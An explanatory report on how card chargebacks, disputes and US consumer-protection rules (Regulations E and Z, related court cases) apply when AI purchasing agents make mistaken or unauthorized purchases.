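# Chargebacks, payment disputes and the reversal of AI agents' mistakes

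## How is a card payment undone, and what changes when an AI agent buys?

A chargeback is the forced return of a card payment from the merchant's side to the cardholder's bank, under the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. It usually begins when a cardholder reports a problem with a charge to the bank, for example that a thief made it, the goods never came or the shop charged twice. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes on its network in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. In the United States, consumers also have rights under federal law, which for electronic payments go back to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978.

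AI systems called purchasing agents have begun to choose things and pay for them by card on users' behalf. An agent can buy the wrong item, buy the same item twice, pay too much or pay a scammer. Whether the user can get the money back, and from whom, depends on procedures that banks and card networks designed for human shoppers.

### The parties, and one $80 purchase

A bank, called the issuer, gives the cardholder a card. Another bank or processor, called the acquirer, handles card payments for the merchant. The card network connects the issuer and acquirer, works out what each owes the other, and writes the rules. In a disclosure to the Bank of Canada, Visa (2025) called this the "four-party" model, a count that excludes the network. The network doesn't deal directly with shoppers. Its rules bind the financial institutions, and Visa tells cardholders to take questions about a charge to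 their issuer.

Suppose a cardholder buys $80 headphones from an online shop. The shop sends the card details to its acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid and the account has $80 available, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. This step is called authorization. If the issuer approves, it sets aside $80 in the account, but no money has moved yet.

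The shop ships the headphones and submits the sale for payment. In clearing, the network sends the final details to the issuer and calculates what each bank owes. In settlement, the banks pay what they owe. Visa settles in daily batches on a net basis, so the $80 is included in a single total that the issuer pays or receives for all its customers' transactions. The acquirer credits the shop, less fees. The $80 comes out of the cardholder's account if the card is a debit card, or goes on the next bill if it is a credit card.

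Settlement between the banks is final, so a chargeback is a second payment in the opposite direction, which the acquirer has agreed in advance to honor.

### Four ways to undo it

The simplest way to undo a card payment is to cancel it before settlement. If the cardholder spots the mistake within the hour, the shop can cancel the sale and the issuer releases the $80. The shop has to do this because Visa's rules bar cardholders from revoking a payment on their own after it is authorized.

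After settlement, the shop can still give a refund by sending an $80 credit back through the network. This requires only the shop's agreement, not proof that anyone did anything wrong. Merchants set their own return policies, and Visa lets them refuse all returns if they disclose this properly. An online shop must present its policy before the purchase, either on the pages leading to checkout, with a "click to accept" step, or beside the button that submits the order.

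A cardholder makes a claim under consumer law against their own bank. In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. If the claim succeeds, the bank owes the customer the money even if it can't recover the loss from anyone else.

A chargeback lets the card issuer reclaim a payment from the merchant's side. The cardholder complains, but the issuer decides whether to file, and network rules determine the outcome. The legal claim and the chargeback often seem like one process to cardholders, since both start with a call to the bank. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body for retail banks, the major networks have voluntarily gone beyond the law by freeing cardholders from all liability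 for unauthorized transactions and adding further chargeback rights, which are funded by fees on merchants.

However, the law and the network rules don't always cover the same disputes. If the law obliges the issuer to refund the $80 but the network rules give it no ground for a chargeback, the issuer bears the loss. Where the network rules protect the cardholder more than the law does, the network can remove that extra protection by changing its rules.

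### The stages of a dispute

Suppose the cardholder does not recognize the $80 charge on the bill and reports it to the issuer. The issuer may ask for a detailed account before deciding whether it has a right to dispute the payment. Visa's April 2024 rulebook forbids issuers to file invalid disputes (Visa, 2024). While the matter is open, the issuer may give the cardholder a provisional credit, a temporary refund that it can take back if the complaint fails.

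The issuer then picks a reason code, the network's label for the ground of the dispute. Visa's *Merchant disputes* page sorts the codes into four families:

- Fraud: the cardholder denies having authorized the payment or taken part in it.
- Authorization: the merchant never obtained the issuer's approval, or went ahead after a refusal.
- Processing errors: the merchant charged the wrong amount, used the wrong currency or account number, or charged twice.
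- Consumer disputes: the cardholder did make the purchase, but the goods never arrived, were counterfeit or did not match their description, or a promised refund never came. Subscriptions that keep charging after cancellation belong here too.

A dispute's reason code determines what proof each side needs and how long the issuer has to file. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, documentation for dispute-handling software, lists 120 calendar days for fraud and processing errors and 75 for authorization.

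Once the issuer files the dispute, the acquirer reviews the transaction, takes the $80 from the shop's account if the dispute is valid, and tells the shop. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence. Visa advises merchants to accept disputes they cannot remedy, because contesting them takes time and money.

If the shop contests the dispute, the next steps depend on the family, and the main difference is who holds the money in the meantime. In a fraud or authorization dispute, the issuer keeps the $80 while the acquirer argues for its return. The acquirer has 30 days to answer with evidence, the issuer has 30 days to respond, and the acquirer then has 10 days to ask the network for arbitration. In a processing-error or consumer dispute, the acquirer also has 30 days to answer, but it gets the money back when it does, so the issuer has to pursue the case. The issuer has 30 days to reply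 with new information, the acquirer has 30 days to respond, and the issuer then has 10 days to file for arbitration. Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* includes a comparable step, called a second presentment, which moves the money from the issuer back to the acquirer.

Under Visa's rules, a bank that misses its deadline becomes responsible for the disputed amount, and if it does not pay, Visa moves the money for it. The deadlines add up, so a fraud dispute that the issuer opens on the last permitted day can reach arbitration 190 days after Visa processed the purchase, and a dispute over a wrong amount can take 220 days to get there.

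In arbitration, the network decides which bank is responsible. Mastercard describes arbitration as the last event in the cycle, although its *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) also lists an appeal process. An $80 sale can rarely be worth that much work to either bank.

Visa offers a separate compliance process for losses that fit no reason code, but only if somebody broke a Visa rule and the bank would not have lost the money had the rule been followed.

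### Who loses an online sale

The merchant bears the loss from any dispute it cannot remedy, and the acquirer covers that loss only when the merchant's account is empty. In a fraud case, the shop usually loses the headphones as well as the $80.

To win a fraud dispute, the shop has to tie the cardholder to the purchase. Visa accepts, among other things, emails or photographs that link the cardholder to the person who received the goods, and proof of delivery to an address that matched the issuer's records. For a download, the shop must show what the buyer downloaded and when, with at least two supporting facts, such as the device's ID or the buyer's name and email address on the shop's customer profile. The link is easier to show for a returning customer, because the shop can point to two purchases on the same card, between 120 days and a year old, that the issuer never reported as fraud.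 The disputed purchase must match those two on the device or internet address and on one further detail, such as the customer's login or delivery address. To continue the dispute against such evidence, the issuer generally has to contact the cardholder again and explain why the cardholder still disputes the charge.

A shop can avoid most of this contest by authenticating the buyer before it takes the payment. The usual technology is 3-D Secure, which Visa offers as Visa Secure. The shop asks the issuer to confirm that the person at the checkout is the cardholder. The issuer may decide from data about the device and the buyer's behavior, or it may ask for more, such as a one-time code. If satisfied, it returns a cryptographic value that the shop attaches to its authorization request. Any later fraud dispute over that payment is invalid and the issuer keeps the loss, which is known as the liability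 shift. If the issuer or cardholder does not take part in 3-D Secure, Visa generally still protects a shop that tried to authenticate the buyer, but a shop that never tried gets no protection.

The same idea applies in physical shops, where a merchant bears the fraud loss if it accepts a counterfeit of a chip card without reading a chip. In both settings, the network assigns the loss to whoever could have checked and didn't, or checked and got it wrong. This gives each side a reason to install better checks, which is probably the rule's most useful effect.

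The liability shift has limits. Visa lets issuers file fraud disputes even after authentication for US sales by certain merchants, including money-transfer firms, online casinos and cryptocurrency sellers. Merchants with excessive fraud can also lose their protection. The shift covers only fraud, so the shop is still liable if an authenticated cardholder's headphones never arrive.

### When an agent does the buying

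In an ordinary online purchase, the cardholder sees the item, the price and the shop before approving the payment. With a purchasing agent, the user gives instructions beforehand and may first hear of the purchase from a notification. The Consumer Bankers Association says the material difference from earlier electronic payments is that the consumer authorizes the payment in advance, subject to conditions, and takes no active part when it happens. Automatic bill payment also works while the customer is away, but it follows a fixed rule, such as paying the electricity bill on the 15th. An agent told to buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old has to choose both the laptop and the seller. A chatbot that recommends a laptop but leaves the buying to the user is not a purchasing agent.

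Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a certain kind of headphones when the price falls to $80. Nine days later the agent finds them at a shop the user has never heard of, and pays. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article from a US law firm, explains why this purchase is awkward for the card networks, whose rules distinguish payments that the cardholder starts from payments that the merchant starts. In the first kind, the cardholder is present and can be authenticated. In the second, a shop charges a stored card with permission given earlier, and the payment carries an identifier that links it to an authenticated purchase. In the headphones example, the user is absent and there is no earlier purchase from this shop to link to.

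Authentication has the same problem. An issuer's 3-D Secure software may weigh up to 150 pieces of data, including the device, location and typing rhythm. An agent that connects from a data center and doesn't use a keyboard looks suspicious, so the issuer asks for a one-time code. According to FBT Gibbons, the purchase then stalls because the agent cannot receive the code, although a user could give an agent access to text messages. But a code that software can read no longer shows that a person was present. The card networks are working on substitutes, and Visa's rulebook has included specific rules for agent purchases since April 2026.

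Smaller safeguards also weaken when an agent buys. The shop still has to present its refund policy before checkout, but the agent may accept it, and the user may never see the page.

AI agents are already buying things, with varying amounts of human approval. On September 17, 2026, Mastercard introduced an option that gives an agent a virtual card and lets it buy online without asking before each purchase (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The cardholder can cap spending, restrict the shops or require approval for each purchase, but none of these controls is compulsory. Meta's agent, Muse, searches for products and goes through the checkout, then asks the user for final approval. Visa was still deploying its own product in September, though it had announced in July that agents were completing live purchases on the websites of participating European merchants (Visa,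 2026).

Shoppers seem less keen than the card companies. Sataua noted that in a survey of US and UK fashion buyers, commissioned by the payments firm ACI Worldwide, only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them. Fashion may be an unusually hard case, because people enjoy choosing clothes more than routine supplies such as printer paper.

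When the user gives final approval, a purchase by an agent is much like an ordinary one, because the user can see the product and the price before any money moves. Most of the harder disputes will come from agents that buy without this approval.

### Why payments make a good test

Card payments have had a standard procedure for decades that determines who may demand a reversal and who pays for the damage. No such procedure exists when an AI agent sends an embarrassing email or deletes the wrong folder. If an $80 card charge is fraudulent, the issuer has 120 days to reverse it based on the cardholder's denial. The shop can respond with its delivery and device records, and it bears the cost unless it authenticated the buyer. Each of these rules is debatable, but they are specific enough to apply to purchases by AI agents and see where they fail.

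Such rules also affect whether people use a new technology. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 Act's limits on consumer liability with giving Americans the confidence to move much of their spending from cash and checks to debit cards. The association is a bankers' lobby with its own reasons to say this, and convenience must have helped, but people plausibly took up debit cards more readily because the law limited their losses from theft.

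The existing rules fit badly when an agent has the user's permission, deals with an honest shop and still buys the wrong headphones. Visa's reason codes deal mainly with cardholders who took no part in a purchase and with merchants who skipped a check, made a clerical error or failed to deliver what they sold. Visa has no code for the agent's mistake, and its compliance process doesn't help when everyone has followed Visa's rules.

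## When does US law treat a payment as unauthorized?

If the card network's rules offer no remedy, the user may still have rights under federal law. Those rights are strongest when a payment is unauthorized, because the law then limits the consumer's loss, often to $50. Regulation E, which covers bank accounts and debit cards, and Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, define "unauthorized" similarly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for both regulations, publishes official comments on how they apply in particular situations.

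### Debit cards and bank accounts

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an unauthorized transfer is one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized only if a "person" other than the consumer initiated it. Consumers who make a payment themselves can't call it unauthorized, even if they made it by mistake. Someone who means to send a friend $80 and types $800 has still initiated the transfer. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a company or a government agency, and does not mention software.

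Actual authority is permission that the consumer really gave. A stranger who poses as the cardholder's assistant has none, even if the shop had good reason to believe the stranger.

The condition that the consumer receive no benefit stops consumers from getting their money back while keeping what the money bought. If a roommate takes a debit card without asking and pays the cardholder's overdue electricity bill, the cardholder has arguably benefited and would struggle to call the payment unauthorized.

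Regulation E also excludes some transfers that would otherwise count as unauthorized. Consumers can't claim for fraud they committed themselves or with an accomplice. Transfers by the bank's own employees are excluded too, though the consumer isn't liable for those anyway. The most important exclusion for purchasing agents covers transfers by anyone to whom the consumer furnished an access device, the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of reaching the account. Such a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

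An official comment applies this to a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given. The consumer is "fully liable". If a woman lends her brother her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $40, and he takes $400, she is liable for the whole $400. Once she tells the bank that her brother may no longer use the card, his later withdrawals can count as unauthorized, even if he still has it. The comment is older than the CFPB's control of the regulation. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, in a version effective from 2010, contains it word for word.

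### Credit cards

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* also require that someone other than the cardholder used the card and that the cardholder got no benefit. But the user must have had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which is harder to show than a lack of actual authority alone.

Implied authority follows from what the cardholder allowed. An employee who is given the company's credit card and told to drive a van to Denver may reasonably assume that she can buy fuel on the way. Apparent authority depends on what a third party, such as a shop, can reasonably infer from the cardholder's words or conduct, and it can exist even when the cardholder never gave permission. Under Regulation Z, state or other applicable law determines whether a person had authority, so the answer can vary by state.

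Unlike Regulation E, Regulation Z has no exclusion for people to whom the cardholder furnished the card, but the result is the same under an official comment. A cardholder who lends a card to someone who exceeds the authority given is liable for the charges, unless the cardholder has notified the issuer that this person may no longer use the card.

### How much the consumer can lose

A consumer's share of the loss from an unauthorized bank transfer depends on how fast they report it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits that share to $50 for consumers who notify the bank within two business days of learning that a card is lost or stolen, and $500 for those who take longer. If the consumer still hasn't reported the first unauthorized transfer 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing it, there is no limit on their loss from transfers made after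 that point and before they notify the bank.

In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Kenneth Benton (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia gives an example in which a thief steals a debit card on January 1 and the cardholder notices that day. The thief takes $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. The bank sends a statement showing both transfers on January 30, and the thief takes another $400 on April 10. Benton calculates that a cardholder who reports the theft on April 11 can owe $900, made up of $50 of the first transfer, $450 of the second and all of the third. Reporting on January 7 would have limited the cardholder's liability to $500, and reporting within two business days would have limited it to $50. The bank can charge more than $50 only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers.

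Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not raise these limits on the consumer's liability, and the bank can't raise them by contract. If no access device was involved, as when a company debits the account electronically without permission, the consumer owes nothing for transfers in the first 60 days after the statement.

Regulation Z is simpler and more favorable to cardholders. A cardholder owes at most $50 for a series of unauthorized uses, or less if the thief obtained less before the cardholder notified the issuer. If a thief orders goods by phone or online with only the card's number, expiration date and security code, the cardholder owes nothing. The issuer can hold the cardholder liable only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user, and those details don't show who is using the card.

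Under the card networks' promise of zero liability, the customer may not owe even these amounts, though Benton notes some exclusions. If a bank includes this promise in the customer's account agreement, Regulation E requires the bank to apply the lower limit. But zero liability covers only unauthorized payments, so it would not help the woman whose brother took $400 unless her bank defined "unauthorized" more broadly than Regulation E does.

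### What the bank must do after a complaint

Section 1005.11 of Regulation E sets out how a bank must handle reported errors, including unauthorized transfers. The consumer has 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report the transfer, by phone or in writing. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it puts a provisional credit in the account within those 10 business days, and up to 90 days for most debit card purchases. The consumer can spend the credit during the investigation, although the bank may hold back up to $50 of it if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorized.

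According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it and report its results within three business days of finishing the investigation. It can't wait for a police report before it starts, or require the customer to contact the merchant first. It also can't rely on a network rule that gives the consumer less protection than the law, such as a deadline that runs from the date of the purchase instead of the date of the statement.

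A merchant can win a Visa fraud dispute with records of two earlier purchases, but the bank may still owe its customer a refund. In a 2019 enforcement action, the CFPB found that a bank had failed to investigate reasonably when it rejected customers' claims only because they had bought from the same merchant before.

A credit card issuer has to investigate a claim of unauthorized use only if it wants to hold the cardholder liable. Regulation Z suggests comparing the disputed purchase with the cardholder's usual spending and checking whether the goods went to the cardholder's home or office. These checks would often count against a user who disputes an AI agent's purchase, because the agent probably had the goods sent to the user's address.

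### When someone with permission goes too far

US courts have considered, mostly in credit card cases, whether a cardholder who set a clear limit should have to pay when someone else ignores it.

In April 1975, Robert Martin lent his American Express card to E. L. McBride, a business associate he did not know well, for use in a joint venture. In June he received a statement for about $5,300. McBride returned the card and soon disappeared, and American Express sued Martin for the money. Martin replied that he had authorized McBride to charge no more than $500, and that before lending the card he had written to American Express asking it not to let the total on his account exceed $1,000.

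The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals, in *Martin v. American Express, Inc* (1978), ruled against Martin on both points. It held that a cardholder who voluntarily lets someone else use a card is responsible for the charges, and that McBride's authority, "if not actual, remained apparent" after he passed the $500 limit. The court knew of no law, contract or trade practice that required an issuer to enforce a limit like the one in Martin's letter, and it thought such a duty would put a "potentially disastrous burden" on issuers. It also worried that if Martin won, dishonest cardholders could let their friends run up hundreds of dollars in charges, report them to the issuer and pay only $50. The court did not accuse Martin of this and called him a victim of "his own generosity".

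The worry about fraud applies equally to AI agents, because a user could ask for a purchase and later deny having wanted it. The argument about the burden on issuers is weaker now, because Mastercard already lets cardholders cap what an agent can spend, and software can easily decline a payment above a set amount. But a cap can't stop an agent from buying the wrong $80 headphones, so it would have helped Martin more than it would help many users of agents.

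Towers World Airways leased a corporate jet from PHH Aviation Systems, which also issued Towers a credit card for fuel and other supplies. Towers let the jet's chief pilot, Fred Schley, use the card, at least for flights carrying its own executives. Another company had agreed to pay for the fuel on charter flights for other clients, but Schley charged $89,025.87 for those flights to Towers's card.

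In *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held Towers liable for the full amount. The Alabama court had refused to apply the general law of agency, but the Second Circuit reasoned that Congress had adopted it by basing the definition on "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The court accepted that Schley might have had no actual authority to buy fuel for charter flights, so the case depended on whether he appeared to the fuel sellers to have it. Pilots customarily carried their planes' credit cards. Schley's card bore the jet's registration number, and he had used it before to buy fuel for the same jet. Only the passengers were different, and that did not alert the sellers that anything was wrong.

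The court in *Towers* left open whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for other purchases. The case is still uncomfortably similar to purchases by AI agents, because a shop that receives an agent's order with valid card details usually can't tell whether the user asked for the headphones it ordered or a different pair.

Towers also argued that PHH knew of the limits on Schley's authority. Courts had disagreed about whether telling the issuer makes any difference. The Second Circuit decided that it doesn't, because expecting an issuer to pass each cardholder's restrictions on to numerous merchants was "totally unrealistic". In its view, Towers could have taken the card back or canceled it. The official comment in Regulation Z is more favorable to cardholders, since it ends their liability once they notify the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.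 But it doesn't state that notice of a partial limit, such as "fuel for our own flights only", binds the issuer.

A limit that the merchant knows about has more force. Paul Stieger lent his Visa card to a Ms. Garrett to rent a car and pay for a hotel on a business trip. She also made other purchases, and Stieger disputed 15 charges. His signature had worn off the card, so Garrett had signed it "P. Stieger". She signed 13 of the charge slips the same way and the other two with her own name. In *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995), the D.C. Court of Appeals held Stieger liable for the 13 charges with the matching signature. It excused him from the other two because a merchant who saw a different name had no good reason to think the cardholder had agreed.

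Stieger said he had written to the hotel to limit its charge to $350. The court accepted that such a letter would have protected him if the hotel had received it, but he couldn't produce a copy and had to pay the full bill. He also won a $3,200 judgment against Garrett but collected only $750 before she disappeared. The right to sue the person who overspent is often worth little. An AI agent's provider would be easier to find, though it might not have agreed to pay.

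Judge Ruiz dissented in *Stieger*. Under ordinary agency law, apparent authority must come from what the cardholder does. Garrett had forged the signature herself, so Ruiz thought the majority was wrong to count it against Stieger. Ruiz added that a credit card is not a master key that entitles its holder to open every door. Ruiz's reading of agency law seems better, but the majority found that nearly every court to consider a voluntarily lent card had ruled against the cardholder. In one Georgia case, a company was held liable for about $27,000 in charges by an employee.

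The outcome changes if the cardholder takes the card back. *Stieger* describes an Oregon case in which a man gave someone his card and PIN for specific purchases. The borrower later stole the card and withdrew money from a cash machine, and the cardholder was not liable to the bank. By analogy, a user who has cut off an agent's access to a card should have a stronger claim over later purchases than one who only told the agent to spend less.

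### Unread statements

Some courts have found apparent authority even where the cardholder didn't knowingly lend a card. In *Minskoff v. American Express Travel Related Services Company Inc*, a company tried to recover $276,334 paid to American Express for fraudulent charges. The trial court refused because the company had failed to examine statements that would have revealed the fraud. In *Carrier v. Citibank*, the Second Circuit later repeated its rule from *Minskoff* that failing to examine such statements is "a negligent omission that creates apparent authority" for charges that would otherwise be unauthorized.

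The D.C. Circuit was less strict in a 2004 case about DBI, an architecture firm whose accounting manager arranged to be added to its American Express account without its knowledge. According to Quimbee's case summary, *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc*, she charged $133,254.79 in personal spending over 10 months and paid the bills with company checks. The court held that the firm created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills, not by failing to read its statements.

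These decisions should concern anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised with a credit card and pays the bill automatically. They probably don't apply to debit cards, because Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer doesn't include apparent authority, and a consumer's negligence can't increase their liability for one. But a debit card holder who ignores statements risks the unlimited losses that begin after 60 days.

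### Scams

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if a caller pretending to be from a bank's fraud department gets a customer to read out the code the bank has just texted her, then uses it to send $900 from her account. If the caller instead persuades her to send the $900 to a "safe" account herself, the transfer is not unauthorized, even though the lie and the loss are the same.

In the first version, someone else initiated the transfer without her permission. The CFPB's FAQs say that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing account information has not furnished an access device, so the CFPB would reject a bank's argument that she furnished one by reading out the code. The official comments also treat a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. The same applies when a hacker makes a transfer with login details taken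 from a shop's computer system, even though the consumer gave them to the shop willingly.

In the second version, the woman initiated the transfer herself, so it doesn't meet the first condition of the definition, even though she would never have paid had she known the truth. Regulation E treats a cash machine withdrawal that a robber forces someone to make as unauthorized, but it has no similar exception for someone who is tricked into paying. Regulation Z's definition also requires someone other than the cardholder to use the card, so a credit card payment that the cardholder personally makes to a scammer isn't unauthorized use either.

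The law has some reason to distinguish payments made by a thief from payments customers make themselves. A bank that acts on stolen credentials has accepted instructions from the wrong person, and banks can improve how they identify customers, whereas a bank that sends money at a customer's request has done what the customer asked. This reasoning is weaker when the victim read out the security code, because the bank's check worked as designed and the victim defeated it. The law still protects that victim, but a victim who was tricked into sending the money bears the whole loss.

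### Which CFPB guidance still stands

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that some of the guidance had gone beyond what the law required, and that it would keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. The withdrawn items on Regulation E were about overdrafts and remittances (transfers of money abroad), not unauthorized payments, according to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of Regulatory Guidance, Interpretive Rules, and Other Documents*.

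The CFPB has not withdrawn its FAQs on stolen credentials. They are not among the withdrawn documents in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on April 2, 2026, and they were still on the CFPB's website in August 2026. But they have less authority than the regulation. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025) explains that such compliance aids present the requirements of existing rules and are not rules themselves. Deleting the FAQs would not change the definition of an unauthorized transfer or the official comments on exceeded authority and fraud. It would mainly give banks more room to argue about what counts as furnishing an access device.

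The bigger change is in enforcement. In December 2024 the CFPB sued three large banks and the operator of Zelle, a network for sending money between bank accounts. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review Payments* reports that the agency alleged customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years because of poor safeguards, and that the banks had failed to investigate complaints reasonably. The CFPB dropped the suit in March 2025. Two months later it withdrew a proposal on how Regulation E applies to newer payment methods, and said it was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general can still bring cases under federal consumer finance law, and consumers can still sue their banks under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which bars banks from removing that right by contract.

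## What can a consumer do about a payment that was authorized but mistaken?

A consumer who orders the wrong part for her dishwasher can't call the payment unauthorized, because she chose the part and paid for it herself, so she needs another ground to get the money back from her bank. Federal law provides several for credit cards and very few for debit cards, and the card networks add more for both. Nearly all of them require that the merchant or the bank did something wrong.

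### Billing errors on a credit card

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 gave credit card holders a right to dispute "billing errors". The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, part of Regulation Z, defines the term to include arithmetic errors, unauthorized charges, charges that the statement doesn't properly identify, credits that the issuer failed to post, and even requests for more information about a charge.

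For shoppers, the most useful kind of billing error is a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver "as agreed". Examples in the official comments include a seller sending something different from what the consumer ordered, sending the wrong quantity, delivering late or delivering to the wrong place, and a consumer refusing a delivery because the goods did not comply with the contract.

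"As agreed" refers to the agreement with the seller, not to what the buyer had in mind. If a woman orders a pump for a model 500 dishwasher but owns a model 600, a shop that sends the model 500 pump has delivered as agreed.

The consumer seems to have a stronger argument under the words "not accepted" if she notices her mistake before the parcel arrives, because she could refuse it at the door. But an issuer would still have good reason to reject her claim. The official example of a refusal involves goods that didn't meet the contract's terms, and under ordinary contract law, a buyer who refuses goods that match the order is usually in breach and may still owe the seller. The regulation's wording doesn't quite settle the point.

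A consumer who has accepted the goods can't use this ground to complain about their quality. If the pump matches its listing but turns out to be noisy, that is not a billing error. State law determines whether the consumer accepted the goods, and installing the pump and running it for a month would normally count as acceptance.

A consumer who pays through an online payment service generally keeps these rights if the service charges her credit card for the full price at the time of the purchase. She doesn't have them if she used the card earlier to load money into an account with the service, or if the card covered only part of the price.

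### Deadlines, and who holds the money

The consumer must send the issuer a written notice that arrives within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. An issuer can choose to accept notices electronically. The consumer doesn't have to contact the merchant first.

The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge the notice and two complete billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. In the meantime the consumer can withhold the disputed amount. In an example from the official comments, a consumer disputes $2 of a $300 bill and pays the other $298 on time. She keeps her interest-free period on everything else, even if the issuer later decides she was wrong about the $2. If she has an automatic payment plan with the issuer, the issuer must leave out the disputed amount if her notice arrives at least three business days before the scheduled payment. The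 issuer can't report her as delinquent for withholding the money, or close her account solely because she disputed a charge in good faith.

The issuer must investigate reasonably before it rejects a claim. If the consumer says that goods never came, the issuer can reject the claim only if it determines that the seller delivered, mailed or sent them as agreed. If the issuer finds no error, it must explain why and, if the consumer asks, give her copies of the evidence that she owes the money. She then has at least 10 days to pay before the issuer can report the amount as late. The issuer doesn't have to investigate again if she repeats the same complaint.

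Once the period for resolving the dispute has passed, the issuer can't take back a credit it gave for the error, even if new evidence shows there was no error. A consumer dispute under Visa's rules can take 100 days from filing to reach arbitration, so the issuer may have to decide what it owes its customer before it knows whether it can recover the money from the merchant's side.

An issuer may also credit the customer without investigating. Utah's Credit Unions' *Card Disputes Outline* (2023), a training document, tells staff, "Much of the time, consumer is gonna win. Get used to it." A bank may well prefer absorbing a small loss to arguing over it, so some consumers who ordered the wrong thing probably get their money back this way, though they have no right to it.

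### Raising a claim against the merchant with the issuer

Section 1026.12(c) of Regulation Z gives credit card holders a second right. If a merchant fails to resolve a dispute over a purchase, the cardholder can raise against the card issuer the claims and defenses she has against the merchant, except tort claims such as negligence. This right can cover disputes about the quality of goods she has already accepted.

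*Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives the example of a $200 product that arrives damaged. If the merchant refuses to take it back, the cardholder can withhold the $200 and any related finance charges until the dispute is settled.

The conditions are stricter than for billing errors. The cardholder must first have tried in good faith to resolve the problem with the merchant. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of her address. The price and distance conditions don't apply if the merchant is the card issuer or has certain close ties to it.

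The distance condition made more sense when people shopped mainly in person. For an online order, state or other applicable law determines where the purchase took place. A purchase from a shop across the country meets the condition if it took place at the buyer's home, but not if it took place at the seller's premises. A cardholder may not know which location counts until someone disputes it.

The right also covers only what the cardholder still owes for the purchase when she first complains to the issuer or the merchant. Suppose her bill is $500, including $120 for the pump. If she complains and then pays $380, the issuer must apply that money to her other purchases first, so the whole $120 stays in dispute. If she pays all $500 before complaining, she has nothing left to withhold. In practice, the deadline for this right is the day she pays the bill, which can fall well before the 60-day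 deadline for reporting a billing error. The two rights are independent, so she can still report a billing error on time after paying in full.

None of this helps much when the buyer alone made the mistake. Under the CFPB's official comment, section 1026.12(c) only preserves claims that the consumer already has against the merchant, and state or other law decides whether those claims are valid. If the shop described the pump accurately and sent the one she ordered, she generally has no claim. She would have one if the shop had wrongly listed the pump as fitting her model, or had promised to take it back and then refused.

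### "Incorrect" transfers on a debit card

For debit cards, Regulation E has its own list of errors. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets it out:

- an unauthorized transfer
- an incorrect transfer to or from the account
- a transfer missing from the statement
- a bookkeeping or computational mistake by the bank
- the wrong amount of cash from a machine
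- a transfer that the bank did not properly identify
- a request for documents or clarification.

Only the "incorrect" transfer category might cover buying the wrong pump. Regulation E doesn't define the word, but the available guidance concerns the transfer of money, not the choice of product. Consumer Compliance Outlook's example is a merchant who accidentally charges a card twice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* suggests that a bank investigating a payment at a store terminal could ask for the sales receipt to verify that the amount transferred matches the purchase amount.

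A $210 charge for a $120 pump is an incorrect transfer, but a $120 charge for a pump that doesn't fit the buyer's dishwasher is a correct transfer for a mistaken purchase. *Resolving Customer/Merchant Disputes with Credit and Debit Cards*, guidance from the banking software company Temenos, likewise says there is no error under Regulation E when the consumer authorized the merchant to debit the account and the merchant took the authorized amount. Nothing in the official comments supports reading "incorrect" in its everyday sense to cover a payment the consumer never meant to make, and that reading would make her bank responsible for almost any purchase she regretted.

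Regulation E usually doesn't help even when the merchant is to blame. If a shop sends a broken pump and refuses to take it back, a credit card holder has rights against her issuer, but a debit card holder generally has none under federal law. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the laws differ because people already used credit cards in shops when Congress passed the Fair Credit Billing Act in 1974, but couldn't yet use debit cards that way when it passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. The gap affects many purchases, since US debit card transactions rose from 8.3 billion a year in 2000 to 47 billion in 2012, while credit card transactions rose from 15.6 billion to 26.2 billion.

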